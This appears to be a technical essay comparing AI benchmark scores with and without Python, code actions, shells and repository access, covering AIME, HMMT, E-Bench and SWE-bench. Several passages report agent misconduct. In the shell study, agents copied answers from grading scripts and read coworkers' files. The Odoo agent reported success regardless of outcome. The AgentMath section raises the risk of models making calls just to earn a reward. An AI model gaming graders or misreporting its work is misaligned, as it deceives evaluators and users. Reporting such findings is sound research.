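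A difference of a few points in this table is weak evidence, because a model's score varies with the test conditions. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open models, scored 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools at high reasoning effort. Cheng and colleagues measured 86.7% for the same model with Python, which is lower than the 91.7% that OpenAI reports without tools. Pairing those last two scores would suggest that Python makes the model worse, but the two teams may have used different reasoning effort or scaffolds. OpenAI published the two scores in each o3 and o4-mini pair four months apart, so those comparisons have a similar but smaller risk of misleading.

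The gains are also averages over whole tests, and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that tools made leading models less accurate on AIME problems that were simple for them.

### Should a hand-calculation contest allow Python?

AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems and may not use a calculator, so giving a model Python arguably makes it a different test. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by 7 and have digits that add up to 10. A person has to work through the cases systematically, but a program can check all 999 numbers in one line, so the model only has to translate the question into code.

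When OpenAI announced the results of o3 and o4-mini, it wrote that access to a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of AIME, and that readers should not compare the models' scores with tools to those of models without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the warning.

The objection is sound for ranking models by their mathematical reasoning. A leaderboard that lists one model with Python and another without it is unfair, and it misrepresents progress if only the newer scores used Python. The objection is weaker against comparing the same model with and without Python, because that comparison is meant to measure the change in difficulty. A company whose assistant will have Python also needs the score with Python to know how often the assistant will get a calculation right.

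Python also helps more with some problems than with others. When Cheng and colleagues chose training examples, they looked for problems that their teacher model solved much more often with the tool than without it. They say that problems with a computational structure tend to benefit most, and those that require a conceptual insight benefit less. The gain from a tool on AIME therefore depends on the contest's mix of the two kinds, and another contest with the same average difficulty could give a different result.

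### Better calculation or no room left?

The gain on AIME could have shrunk because models became better at calculating in text, or because the test ran out of room to show a difference. A simple model helps to separate these explanations. Let a be the chance that a language model finds a method that works, and let c be the chance that it then carries out the method correctly in text. Assume that the interpreter carries out every method correctly. With p and q as the scores without and with the tool,

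p = a · c and q = a, so c = p / q and the gain is q − p = a(1 − c).

The ratio p / q therefore estimates how reliably the model can do in text what it can do with Python. We can test this on the open gpt-oss models while keeping the problems and weights fixed, because users can set the models' reasoning effort to low, medium or high. At higher settings, the model writes more before it answers. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored as follows:

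| Reasoning effort | Tool off (p) | Tool on (q) | Gain in points | Errors removed | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.4% | 72.9% | 22.5 | 45% | 0.69 |
| Medium | 80.0% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 58% | 0.87 |
| High | 92.5% | 97.9% | 5.4 | 72% | 0.94 |

The gain from tools falls from 22.5 points at low effort to 5.4 at high effort. In the simple model, this is because the language model executes its methods better in text, which raises c from 0.69 to 0.94. The language model also finds a workable method more often at high effort, so if c had stayed at 0.69, the gain would have risen to about 30 points. Longer reasoning can partly replace the interpreter. Without tools, going from low to medium effort added 29.6 points, more than the tools added at low effort.

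OpenAI labels the second condition only "with tools", and these models can use a web browser as well as Python, so the estimate of c may be somewhat too low. On AIME 2024 the gain also shrank as effort increased, from 19.1 points to 0.8, but the share of errors removed fell from 44% to 19%. At high effort, the model with tools missed 3.4% of the problems, or about one of the 30. If one problem requires an idea the model rarely produces, Python will not help much with it, and the share of errors removed will be low even if the tool works well.

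By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2's perfect score means that c has reached 1 on AIME 2025. The model could find a method for every problem and carry it out in text. This is an improvement over the models of 2024, although the problems had been public for most of a year and may have influenced its training. But AIME calculations are short enough for a teenager to do on paper, and once a model can do them all in text, the test can't measure how much Python would help with longer ones. Both explanations for the shrinking gain are therefore correct, and they describe the same change.

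If a model scores as well on AIME without a Python interpreter as with one, that is weak evidence that it can do longer calculations without one. In the experiment by Koplow and colleagues, two leading models of 2026 still needed code execution for nearly all of the long problems.

### Harder problems with Python alone

AIME is too easy for current models, so the useful evidence comes from harder problem sets. Cheng and colleagues tested TRICE-30B with and without Python on five of them. They ran each question eight times and allowed up to 128 interpreter calls per answer. HMMT is a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT, and IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad-level problems with short answers. ByteDance compiled BeyondAIME to be harder than AIME. APEX contains national and international olympiad problems on which most open models score close to zero.

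| Test | Tool off (p) | Tool on (q) | Gain in points | Errors removed | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 10.0 | 93% | 0.90 |
| HMMT 2025 | 81.7% | 92.5% | 10.8 | 59% | 0.88 |
| BeyondAIME | 71.0% | 82.5% | 11.5 | 40% | 0.86 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 72.3% | 80.3% | 8.0 | 29% | 0.90 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 16.7 | 17% | 0 |

On the first four tests, the model's score without Python was between 86% and 90% of its score with Python. The share of errors that Python removed varies much more, because on the harder tests the model more often lacks a workable method and fails with or without an interpreter. Python raised the model's score by nearly the maximum possible 10.8 points on AIME, but by only 11.5 of a possible 29 points on BeyondAIME.

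APEX is an exception, since the model solved none of its problems using text alone. Some of these problems may require searches too long to fit within the limit of about 80,000 tokens per answer. But all the APEX scores in the paper are multiples of 1/36, so the 16.7% score may come from as few as six correct attempts.

The way models used the interpreter had also changed since 2022. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash classify how TRICE-30B used code in the problems it solved. TRICE-30B used Python more often to explore, for example by computing small cases to find a pattern or by searching through combinations, than just to get arithmetic right. The simple model above leaves out exploration. If Python helps a language model find a method, then q is higher than a, and the ratio p / q reflects both weak calculation and failure to find a method.

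TRICE-30B with Python also outscored two much larger text-only models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, on HMMT, BeyondAIME and IMOAnswerBench. Without Python, it scored below both models on all three tests, so the tool accounts for its whole lead. The 2022 comparison between Codex and PaLM was similar, except that Codex was ahead of PaLM even in prose.

### How training affects the gain

Access to Python doesn't necessarily help a model. Before the extra training, Qwen3-30B's reasoning version scored 66.0% on BeyondAIME without the tool and 58.0% with it, even though it almost never called the tool. The 4-billion-parameter version likewise fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. Merely offering the models a tool apparently disrupted their reasoning.

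One of the problems shows how an untrained model can waste a call to Python. Qwen3-30B worked through a counting problem in prose and got 2420/32, or 75.625. A count must be a whole number, so the result revealed a mistake. The model then made its only Python call, running a program with the same faulty assumptions that rounded the result down to 75. TRICE-30B ran code at several points and reached the correct answer of 88.

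Training can also make the tool gain look larger than it is. At an early stage, Cheng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on examples that used Python. It then scored 53.5% on BeyondAIME with the tool and 34.1% without it, an apparent gain of 19.4 points. But the original model had scored 54.3% without the tool, so the tool had only made up for damage done by the training. Without the tool, the trained model wrote programs, invented their outputs and continued from there instead of reasoning in prose, and 44% of its answers ran into the length limit. Mixing text-only examples into the training data brought the score without the tool back up to 49.0%.

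The final TRICE-30B does not have this problem, because its text scores match or exceed the original model's. Averaged over the paper's five tests, the original model scored 67.1% in text, while TRICE-30B scored 72.8% in text and 81.9% with Python. Training therefore accounted for 5.7 points of the 14.8-point improvement, and the tool for 9.1. Comparing only the first and last scores would overstate Python's contribution.

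Different training methods also produce very different results with the same tool. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave their model an extra reward for correct answers that used code, and the reward grew with the number of calls up to a limit. Their 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.4% on AIME 2025 with an interpreter, while Qwen3-30B's reasoning version scored 88.8% without one. Cheng and colleagues avoided such rewards because a model might learn to make calls just to earn them. They trained instead on problems difficult enough to make Python useful.

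These results make it hard to infer a trend across models from different years. Codex wrote programs because the prompt contained examples of them, whereas OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini through reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools. A newer model may gain more from Python because its developer trained it to use Python well. It may gain less because it calculates better in text or because it had little practice with the tool.

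### Harder questions for the leading models

TRICE-30B is a small model by 2026 standards, and the leading models now solve nearly all HMMT problems too. GPT-5.2 scored 99.4% on the February 2025 problems without tools, up from 93.3% for GPT-5 and 81.7% for o3. For the strongest models, developers more often report scores both with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, including mathematics.

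| Model | Tools off | Tools on | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 14.9% | 19.0% | 4.1 | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.7% | 42.7% | 17.0 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% | 13.4 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the score without tools rose by 8.8 points and the score with tools by only 2.8, so the gain from tools shrank from 17 points to 11. This can't be a ceiling effect, because even with tools, both models failed more than half the questions. It is the best sign in these figures that the gap can close before scores approach the maximum.

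It is unclear whether better calculation closed the gap, because the effects of Python and web search can't be separated in these results. OpenAI gave its models both tools, and the tools for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also included web search. A newer model that has learned more facts needs to look up fewer of them, so its gain from tools would shrink even if it calculated no better than before. Many of the questions also lie outside mathematics.

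CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, gives a cleaner figure for GPT-5.2. The model scored 82.1% without tools and 88.7% with Python, which removed 37% of its errors. Although CharXiv does not test contest mathematics, the result shows that an interpreter can still help a model that did not need one on AIME.

FrontierMath would be the obvious place to look for a gain in mathematics itself. The benchmark consists of 338 original problems by expert mathematicians, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

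Epoch AI's standard prompt always offers Python. The model may run as many programs as it likes, each for up to 30 seconds, within a budget of a million tokens, and it can use SymPy and other mathematical libraries. OpenAI also used Python when it reported 26.3% for GPT-5 and 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers. These scores measure the progress of models using Python, but they don't measure how much Python adds, because nobody tested the models without it.

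To get a text-only score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI would have to remove the Python tool and also require models to submit the answer itself instead of a program that computes it. A model submits its answer to a FrontierMath problem as a Python function, which the scoring software runs for up to 30 seconds. Without the Python tool, a model could still put a long calculation or a search into that function and have the scoring software run it. The model would not see the result or be able to correct the program, but the same was true of Codex in 2022.

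## Does acting through code beat choosing from a fixed list of tools?

In the mathematics tests, models used Python to work out answers, but many agents also have to take actions, such as booking a room or placing an order. Developers usually give them a fixed list of tools, each a ready-made function with a name and a few fields to fill in. With direct calls, the model picks a tool, fills in its fields and receives the result as text. Alternatively, it can write a program, with loops and conditions, that calls several of these functions, and the scaffold runs it.

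### One order, placed both ways

Suppose the bookshop has 12 wholesalers and wants 20 copies of a novel from the cheapest one that can deliver within five days. The agent has three tools, which list the wholesalers, get a quote and place an order. With direct calls, the model requests the list in the first turn and one quote in each of the next 12. It places the order in turn 14 and reports to the owner in turn 15. Many recent models can request several calls at once, which would cut this to four turns, but the model would still have to compare the 12 quotes in text.

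An agent that acts through code could write this instead:

```
best = None
for wholesaler in list_wholesalers():
    quote = get_quote(wholesaler, novel, copies=20)
    if quote.days <= 5 and (best is None or quote.price < best.price):
        best = quote
print(place_order(best))
```

The program makes the same 14 calls in a single turn, and the model reports the result in a second. If the shop wanted 30 titles, each from its own cheapest wholesaler, making direct calls one at a time would take 392 turns, while a program with one more loop would still take two. The quotes also stay in the program's variables, so they don't fill up the model's input.

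The drawback is that the model writes the program before seeing any quotes. If delivery times arrive as text ("3 days") rather than numbers, the program stops with an error and the model needs another turn. If the prices leave out shipping, the program may order from the wrong wholesaler without raising an error.

### The first broad comparison

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, called acting through code CodeAct and tested it on 17 models. They first used API-Bank, a benchmark where each task needed only one tool call, so loops and variables couldn't help. The models wrote the call as Python, as JSON (a common format for structured data) or as a line of text in a set form. Python was the most accurate format for only 8 of the 17 models. The newest version of GPT-4 in the test scored 76.7% with Python and 82.7% with JSON. The researchers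 suspect that the developers of some closed models, which are available only as a service, had trained them specifically on JSON calls.

Wang and colleagues wrote a benchmark, M³ToolEval, for tasks that combine several tools. Its 82 tasks cover areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, and the models had up to ten turns for each. The same GPT-4 model solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It took an average of 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with either alternative.

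The turn limit accounts for part of both differences. A run ended only when the model gave the right answer or reached ten turns, so every failure counted as ten turns. Solved tasks alone averaged about 4 turns with code and between 5 and 6 with the other formats. A model that could make only one direct call per turn also couldn't solve any task that needed more than ten calls.

The paper counts code as the best format for 12 of the 17 models, but two of those are ties, one at zero. Claude Instant, a small closed model, did much better with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%), and four other models also did worse with code. Most of the clear gains were among closed models. No open model solved more than 13.4% of the tasks with code, which Wang and colleagues attribute to weak problem-solving and difficulty following complex instructions without examples. They then trained two open models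 of similar size on a mixture that included about 7,000 recorded runs of agents using code, which raised Mistral-7B's score from 0% to 12.2% but left a Llama 2 model at zero.

### Adding code to agents that already have tools

CodeAct replaced tool calls with code, whereas *E-Bench*, by Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), measures the effect of letting agents run code in addition to using their tools. It has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner, each with 25 to 33 tools. In one task, the agent has to find the earliest hour when four colleagues are free, book the smallest suitable room, add the meeting to everyone's calendar and create a group chat. A run succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one exactly. Agents work either with the tools alone or with the added ability to write Python programs that call the tools but can't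 access the database directly.

Across 11 models, the average success rate rose from 54.6% to 63.9% with code, a gain of 9.3 points. Every model improved, by amounts ranging from 3.1 points for Grok-4.5 to 19.9 for Gemini-3.5-Flash. However, the two averages may not cover the same tasks, because the scores with code for nine of the models fit a total of 284 tasks rather than 323. The safer figure is the average gain of 7.8 points that Zheng and colleagues report for an identical set of 265 tasks in both conditions.

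With code, the agents issued 15.9 requests per task instead of 60.4, because one program could contain many calls. The number of turns fell less, from 14.9 to 9.9, because the models already requested several calls per turn without code. Claude Opus 4.8's average cost per task fell from $3.40 to $0.83.

Zheng and colleagues labelled each task with the abilities it requires:

| What the task requires | Tasks | Success without code | Gain in points |
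|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by several conditions | 72 | 51.9% | 10.6 |
| Retrieving all the relevant data | 197 | 53.6% | 10.1 |
| Counting, ranking and other calculations | 159 | 52.9% | 9.5 |
| Carrying a change through related records | 106 | 60.1% | 8.8 |
| Using earlier results in later steps | 207 | 54.1% | 8.7 |
| Judging exact thresholds and limits | 144 | 57.4% | 7.6 |

The paper concludes that code helps more with computation than with reasoning and decisions. The ranking fits that conclusion, but the top and bottom differ by only three points. The average task has 2.7 labels, so many tasks that depend on a threshold also require a lot of retrieval, which makes the comparison less clear.

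One failed run shows a kind of mistake that code would not prevent. A player of the game wanted to mark a friend as a favourite. The friendship record had one favourite field for each direction of the friendship, and the model, Tencent's Hy3, set the wrong one. It later set the right field but never cleared the wrong one, so the task failed. A program written with the same misunderstanding would have made the same change.

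### Short tasks and long ones

If programs help by replacing repeated tool calls, they should help most when a task needs many calls. Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such tasks for *I-PTC*. In one, the agent has to buy everything on a grocery list while spending as little cash as possible. The user has gift cards for several stores, but not every store carries every item. The main tasks required an average of 88 calls. Writing programs instead of making direct calls raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 67.9% to 82.8%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 61.8% to 84.2%, and GPT 5.4's from 18.6% to 71.5%.

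GPT 5.4's starting score may have been low partly because it stopped before it had all the data. With direct calls, it used fewer than half as many tokens as Gemini. A prompt that told it to keep going might have reduced the gain from using programs. The smallest models Mao and colleagues tested, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did slightly worse with programs than with direct calls.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested much shorter tasks in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, such as finding the area of a triangle by calling the right function. Across 14 models, the average score was 78.6% with JSON calls and 77.0% with programs. Three OpenAI models account for the deficit. They lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote the symbol for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made longer programs invalid. The other 11 models averaged 4.3 points more with programs. The scaffold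 ran each program only once, so a model could not correct it after an error.

Patel and colleagues also found a limit on how many direct calls Claude Sonnet 5 could make at once. It made every required call when a task needed up to 70, but never made all of them when a task needed 100. When it used a program instead, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 both ways.

In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared programs with direct tool calls on office work, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One benchmark simulates a software company, and the other consists of tasks in banking, consulting and law. As in the other studies, the programs could call only the tools on the list.

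| Study | Calls per task | Gain from programs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | one or a few for most tasks | −1.6 |
| Mak and colleagues, banking, consulting and law | 13 (median) | −1.5 |
| Mak and colleagues, software company | 14 (median) | 3.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 60 (mean) | 9.3 |
| Mao and colleagues | 88 (mean, main tasks) | 14.9 to 52.9 for the three models above |

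The gain grows with the number of calls, as the bookshop example suggests. But the studies used different models and tasks, and only Zheng and colleagues let agents mix programs with direct calls, so the table shows a pattern rather than a measured relationship.

### Is it the program or the wider access?

With a shell, an agent can combine the tools on a list, and it can also contact a service in ways the list doesn't cover or open a file with any software on the machine. Mak and colleagues separated these effects by also testing agents that had only a shell.

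| Comparison | Software company | Banking, consulting and law |
|---|---|---|
| Programs limited to the list, against direct calls | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.2) | −1.5 (−3.9 to 0.9) |
| Shell, against direct calls | 24.6 (20.6 to 29.0) | 6.2 (3.6 to 8.7) |
| Shell and list, against shell alone | −0.6 (−3.0 to 1.9) | −0.2 (−2.4 to 1.9) |

The figures are differences in average score in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The shell raised scores far more than programs limited to the listed tools did, so loops and variables alone can't explain its advantage. Wider access probably explains much of it, but familiarity may matter too. Developers train leading models to use shells, while the restricted Python environment was less familiar. In the software company, 35% of the programs submitted to the Python environment failed, compared with 7% of direct calls.

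The result also depends on how good the tool list is. The software-company benchmark didn't have one, so Mak and colleagues wrote a list with 60 entries, and a better list might have narrowed the gap. During development, some agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking them. Before the final runs, the researchers blocked both forms of cheating, which would have inflated the shell's advantage.

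*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that plain shell agents also matched or outperformed agents with ready-made tools on simpler tasks that took only a few calls to one platform.

Once an agent can run any code, its other tools may affect cost more than success. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested this on two commercial programming agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, in three set-ups. The first had the agent's usual tools. The second had a shell and tools for reading and searching files, but no editing tools. The third had a single tool for running Python and shell code, which kept its variables between calls. All three set-ups could run code, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from code execution.

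The agents attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, three times each. The table compares the code-only set-up with the cheaper of the other two:

| Task | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | 2.5 |
| Software repair | Claude Code | 14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 |
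| Software repair | Codex | −19.9% | 0.3 |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant, although samples of about 100 tasks could be too small to detect a difference of a few points. On computation tasks, the shell-only set-up cost less than the usual tools but more than the code-only set-up. On repairs, the shell-only set-up was the most expensive choice for Codex.

A specialised tool can save work, as Claude Code's repairs show. With an editing tool, the model supplies the old line and the new one. With code only, it has to write a script that opens the file, makes the replacement and saves the result, and its output grew by 40%. But most of the extra cost came from failed repairs, and the difference in cost shrank to 4.1% on repairs that succeeded in all three set-ups. Codex, by contrast, saved money by combining several searches in one script and printing only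 the parts it needed. Yang and colleagues could restrict Codex only by telling it not to use its editing tool, but it used the tool in fewer than 1% of recorded events.

### Business rules that code doesn't check

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave an agent only a shell and had it run parts of a fictional company. The company used Odoo, a real software package for managing sales, stock and staff. In a typical task, two customers wanted chairs by different dates and within different budgets, and the agent had to decide what to take from stock and what to manufacture while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%.

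With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as choosing the cheapest vendor or creating an invoice, although it had little documentation for Odoo. Its performance fell sharply as the researchers added constraints. GPT-5's plans were as good or better, but it scored lower because it called Odoo's functions incorrectly more often.

Some failures came from programs that ran without any error, because Odoo rejects a misspelled field name but accepts an order that breaks company policy. When the agent was told to order only from American vendors, it checked whether a vendor's name contained words such as "American" or "Northern", although the database recorded each vendor's country. In another task, it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge in the database, found none and concluded that someone had already thrown the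 boards away. It also split an employee's holiday into separate days when the rules required consecutive ones. It almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right.

A fixed list of tools can prevent some of these mistakes. The developer could write an ordering tool that rejects any vendor outside the United States, just as a bank's transfer tool can block a transfer that would overdraw an account. The model then couldn't break the rule even if it misunderstood it. Ivanov and colleagues did not test an agent with such tools, so their results don't show how many failures the tools would have prevented. Such a tool would not have found the cheapest way to supply the chairs, which the agent failed to do even on tasks of medium difficulty.

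## How much does access to the repository add when models repair software?

When a model repairs software, a shell lets it look through the project's files and run the project's code. The first experiments added both abilities at once, so their large gains don't show which one matters more. A later experiment let the model look through the files but not run the code.

### A real bug report and hidden tests

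Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task consists of an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and the project's repository, which holds all its files as they stood before the developers resolved the issue. The model has to produce a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The average issue has 195 words, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code. The developers' own fixes changed an average of 33 lines.

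A model's patch succeeds only if it passes hidden tests. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 changes that developers had proposed to these projects, and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and altered the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. A model's patch has to pass the tests that went from failing to passing, plus others that check whether existing functions still work.

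Suppose the bookshop's ordering software is one of these projects, and a user reports that an order with two discount codes shows a negative total. The fault is in a function that rounds prices, in a file that contains no reference to discounts. The hidden tests would place such an order and check the total, then check that ordinary orders are still handled correctly.

Many researchers use one of two smaller versions of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes. According to *UTBoost* (2025), SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that passed screening by 93 professional developers, whom OpenAI recruited to remove vague issues and unsuitable tests.

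### One look at selected files

The models of 2023 couldn't take in a whole repository, so Jimenez and colleagues gave them selected files. A standard search formula called BM25 ranked the files by how well their words matched the issue, and the prompt included as many of the top files as would fit. The model read them once and wrote a patch. It could not open another file, run anything or correct a mistake, so this retrieval-only baseline is a text-only system.

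Claude 2 had the best score in the original test, 1.96%. Claude 3 Opus later reached 3.79%, and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%.

Some of these failures had little to do with repairing code. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search found all the files that needed changing in only about 40% of tasks, and none of them in almost half. In the bookshop example, it would return files about discounts and miss the one about rounding. Raising the limit brought in more of the right files, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% at 13,000 tokens to 1.22% at 50,000, apparently because the extra code distracted it. A patch also has to match the lines it replaces, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's could be applied.

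### The first agents

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) lets the model explore the repository for itself. It builds on a shell and adds commands designed for language models. One searches the files and returns a short summary, another shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and a third replaces a range of lines, rejecting any edit that breaks Python's syntax. The model can also run the project's code and tests.

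SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the full benchmark. Accounts of this jump usually start from 1.96% or 3.8%, but those scores belong to Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus. Yang and colleagues also give scores for the same model both ways:

| Model | Retrieval only | SWE-agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% | 11.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% | 6.7 |

Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval only but scored lower as an agent, so the text-only scores did not predict how the models would rank as agents. GPT-4 Turbo's average cost rose from $0.13 with retrieval only to $1.59 as an agent.

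On SWE-bench Lite, Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary shell. It solved 2.67% of the tasks with retrieval only, 11.00% with the shell and 18.00% with SWE-agent. The shell added 8.3 points, and SWE-agent's interface added another 7.0. The paper's introduction gives the second gain as 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt and scored 7.33%. SWE-agent's prompt had an example. Without one, SWE-agent scored 16.3%, which is 9.0 points more than that shell agent. A fair estimate of what the interface added is therefore 7 to 9 points.

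Removing the editing command lowered the score most, by 7.7 points, while removing the search commands lowered it by only 2.3. A search command that showed results one at a time lowered the score by 6.0 points, more than having no search commands at all. With that command, the model tended to go through every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window. All these variants could still run code, so comparing them doesn't measure how much running code contributed.

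Stronger models depend less on help with reading and editing code. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents commands that read and edit whole functions by name instead of matching lines of text. This raised leading models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 1.2 to 5.0 points. The small GPT-5-nano gained 20.8 points, because the share of its attempts that ended without a patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%.

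### A fixed sequence without an agent

In July 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed to choose its own actions at all. Their system, also called Agentless, takes every issue through the same steps:

1. The model receives a list of the repository's folders and files and picks the suspicious ones. A separate search by meaning suggests more, and the system keeps three.
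2. The model receives an outline of those files, with the names of classes and functions but not their contents, and picks the relevant parts.
3. It receives the full code of those parts and chooses the places to edit. It does this four times, because the choices may differ.
4. For each of the four sets of places, it writes ten patches.
5. The system runs tests on the 40 patches and submits the most common one among those that do best.

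In the bookshop example, the model might notice a file called "prices.py" in the first step, although the issue never mentions rounding.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.00% of SWE-bench Lite and cost an average of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.33% and cost an average of $2.53 per issue. Eight closed commercial systems scored higher than Agentless, the best of them reaching 43.00%, but no open-source agent did. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless solved 38.80% and SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved 23.20%.

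This was strong evidence against the claim that software repair required an agent free to plan its own work. It was much weaker evidence against giving the model access to the repository, because Agentless shows the model the file list, the outlines and the relevant code in turn. Agentless also runs code, though only to choose among finished patches. Xia and colleagues measured what that contributed:

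| How Agentless chooses among 40 patches | Solved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Most common patch, no code run | 25.67% |
| Also runs the project's existing tests | 27.00% |
| Also runs a new test that reproduces the issue | 32.00% |

Running code added 6.3 points. Most of this gain came from new tests written by the model, even though many were wrong. The model wrote a test that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 issues, but the developers' fixes passed only 94 of these tests. Agentless reduced the effect of wrong tests by running the existing tests first and ignoring any new test that every patch failed.

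Agentless is a text-only system when it chooses patches by vote alone, and it solved 25.67% of the tasks this way with GPT-4o. The retrieval-only baseline, which is also text-only, solved 2.67% with GPT-4 Turbo. The change of model probably explains little of the difference, since SWE-agent scored 18.00% with GPT-4 Turbo and 18.33% with GPT-4o. The rest must come from better selection of code, a simpler format for edits and the choice among 40 patches. A low text-only score may therefore reflect a poor scaffold as much as the lack of tools.

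Because Agentless follows a fixed sequence, it can't go back and look in another file if every patch fails the tests, a limitation that *PatchPilot* (2025) also points out. Agentless did about as well as the best commercial agents when the issue contained some clue to the faulty code, but the agents did better when there was no clue. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the agents' search tools.

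OpenAI adopted Agentless to report the scores of GPT-4o and its first o1 models, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a modified version to train and test its models.

### Scores in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* table with 97.00%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. Vals AI, which tests models independently of their developers, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because it is saturated. Of the 88 results in the table, 84 come from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a shell. The special commands that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by at least 7 points are evidently no longer necessary for a high score.

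None of the 88 results is retrieval-only, and the rise from 1.96% to 97.00% also reflects better models and an easier selection of tasks. The rise therefore doesn't measure how much access to the repository adds for a current model. A shell alone is clearly not enough for a high score, since Command A scored only 7.80% with the same scaffold as Claude Opus 5. Budgets and scaffolds also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade of the scaffold, test environments and token limits.

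A current model might score far above 1.96% with retrieval alone, because it could read many more files at once and would probably write fewer patches that don't fit the code. The Agentless result with voting alone, from a 2024 model, already suggests this.

### Agents that can read but not run

Rombaut's survey of scaffolds found that every agent free to choose its actions could read, search, edit and execute code. Comparing such an agent with a retrieval-only system changes all four abilities at once. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent and restricted only code execution.

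The study examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, with averages ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one scaffold to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. The experiment then used three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted 200 tasks once in each of five modes, for 3,000 attempts in total.

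- **Prohibited:** the prompt forbade tests and project scripts, and the other software that the project needs was not installed.
- **Quota 1 and Quota 3:** the agent had a budget of one or three points. A test run cost one point and a script 0.3.
- **Budget-guided:** the agent could run anything, but the prompt reminded it that each run had a cost.
- **Unrestricted:** the agent could run anything.

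Even in the prohibited mode, the agents could list, search, read and edit every file in the repository, with no limit on turns, and could run short commands in a bare Python interpreter.

| Agent | Tasks | Prohibited | Quota 1 | Quota 3 | Budget-guided | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code | Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
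| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex | Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode | Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

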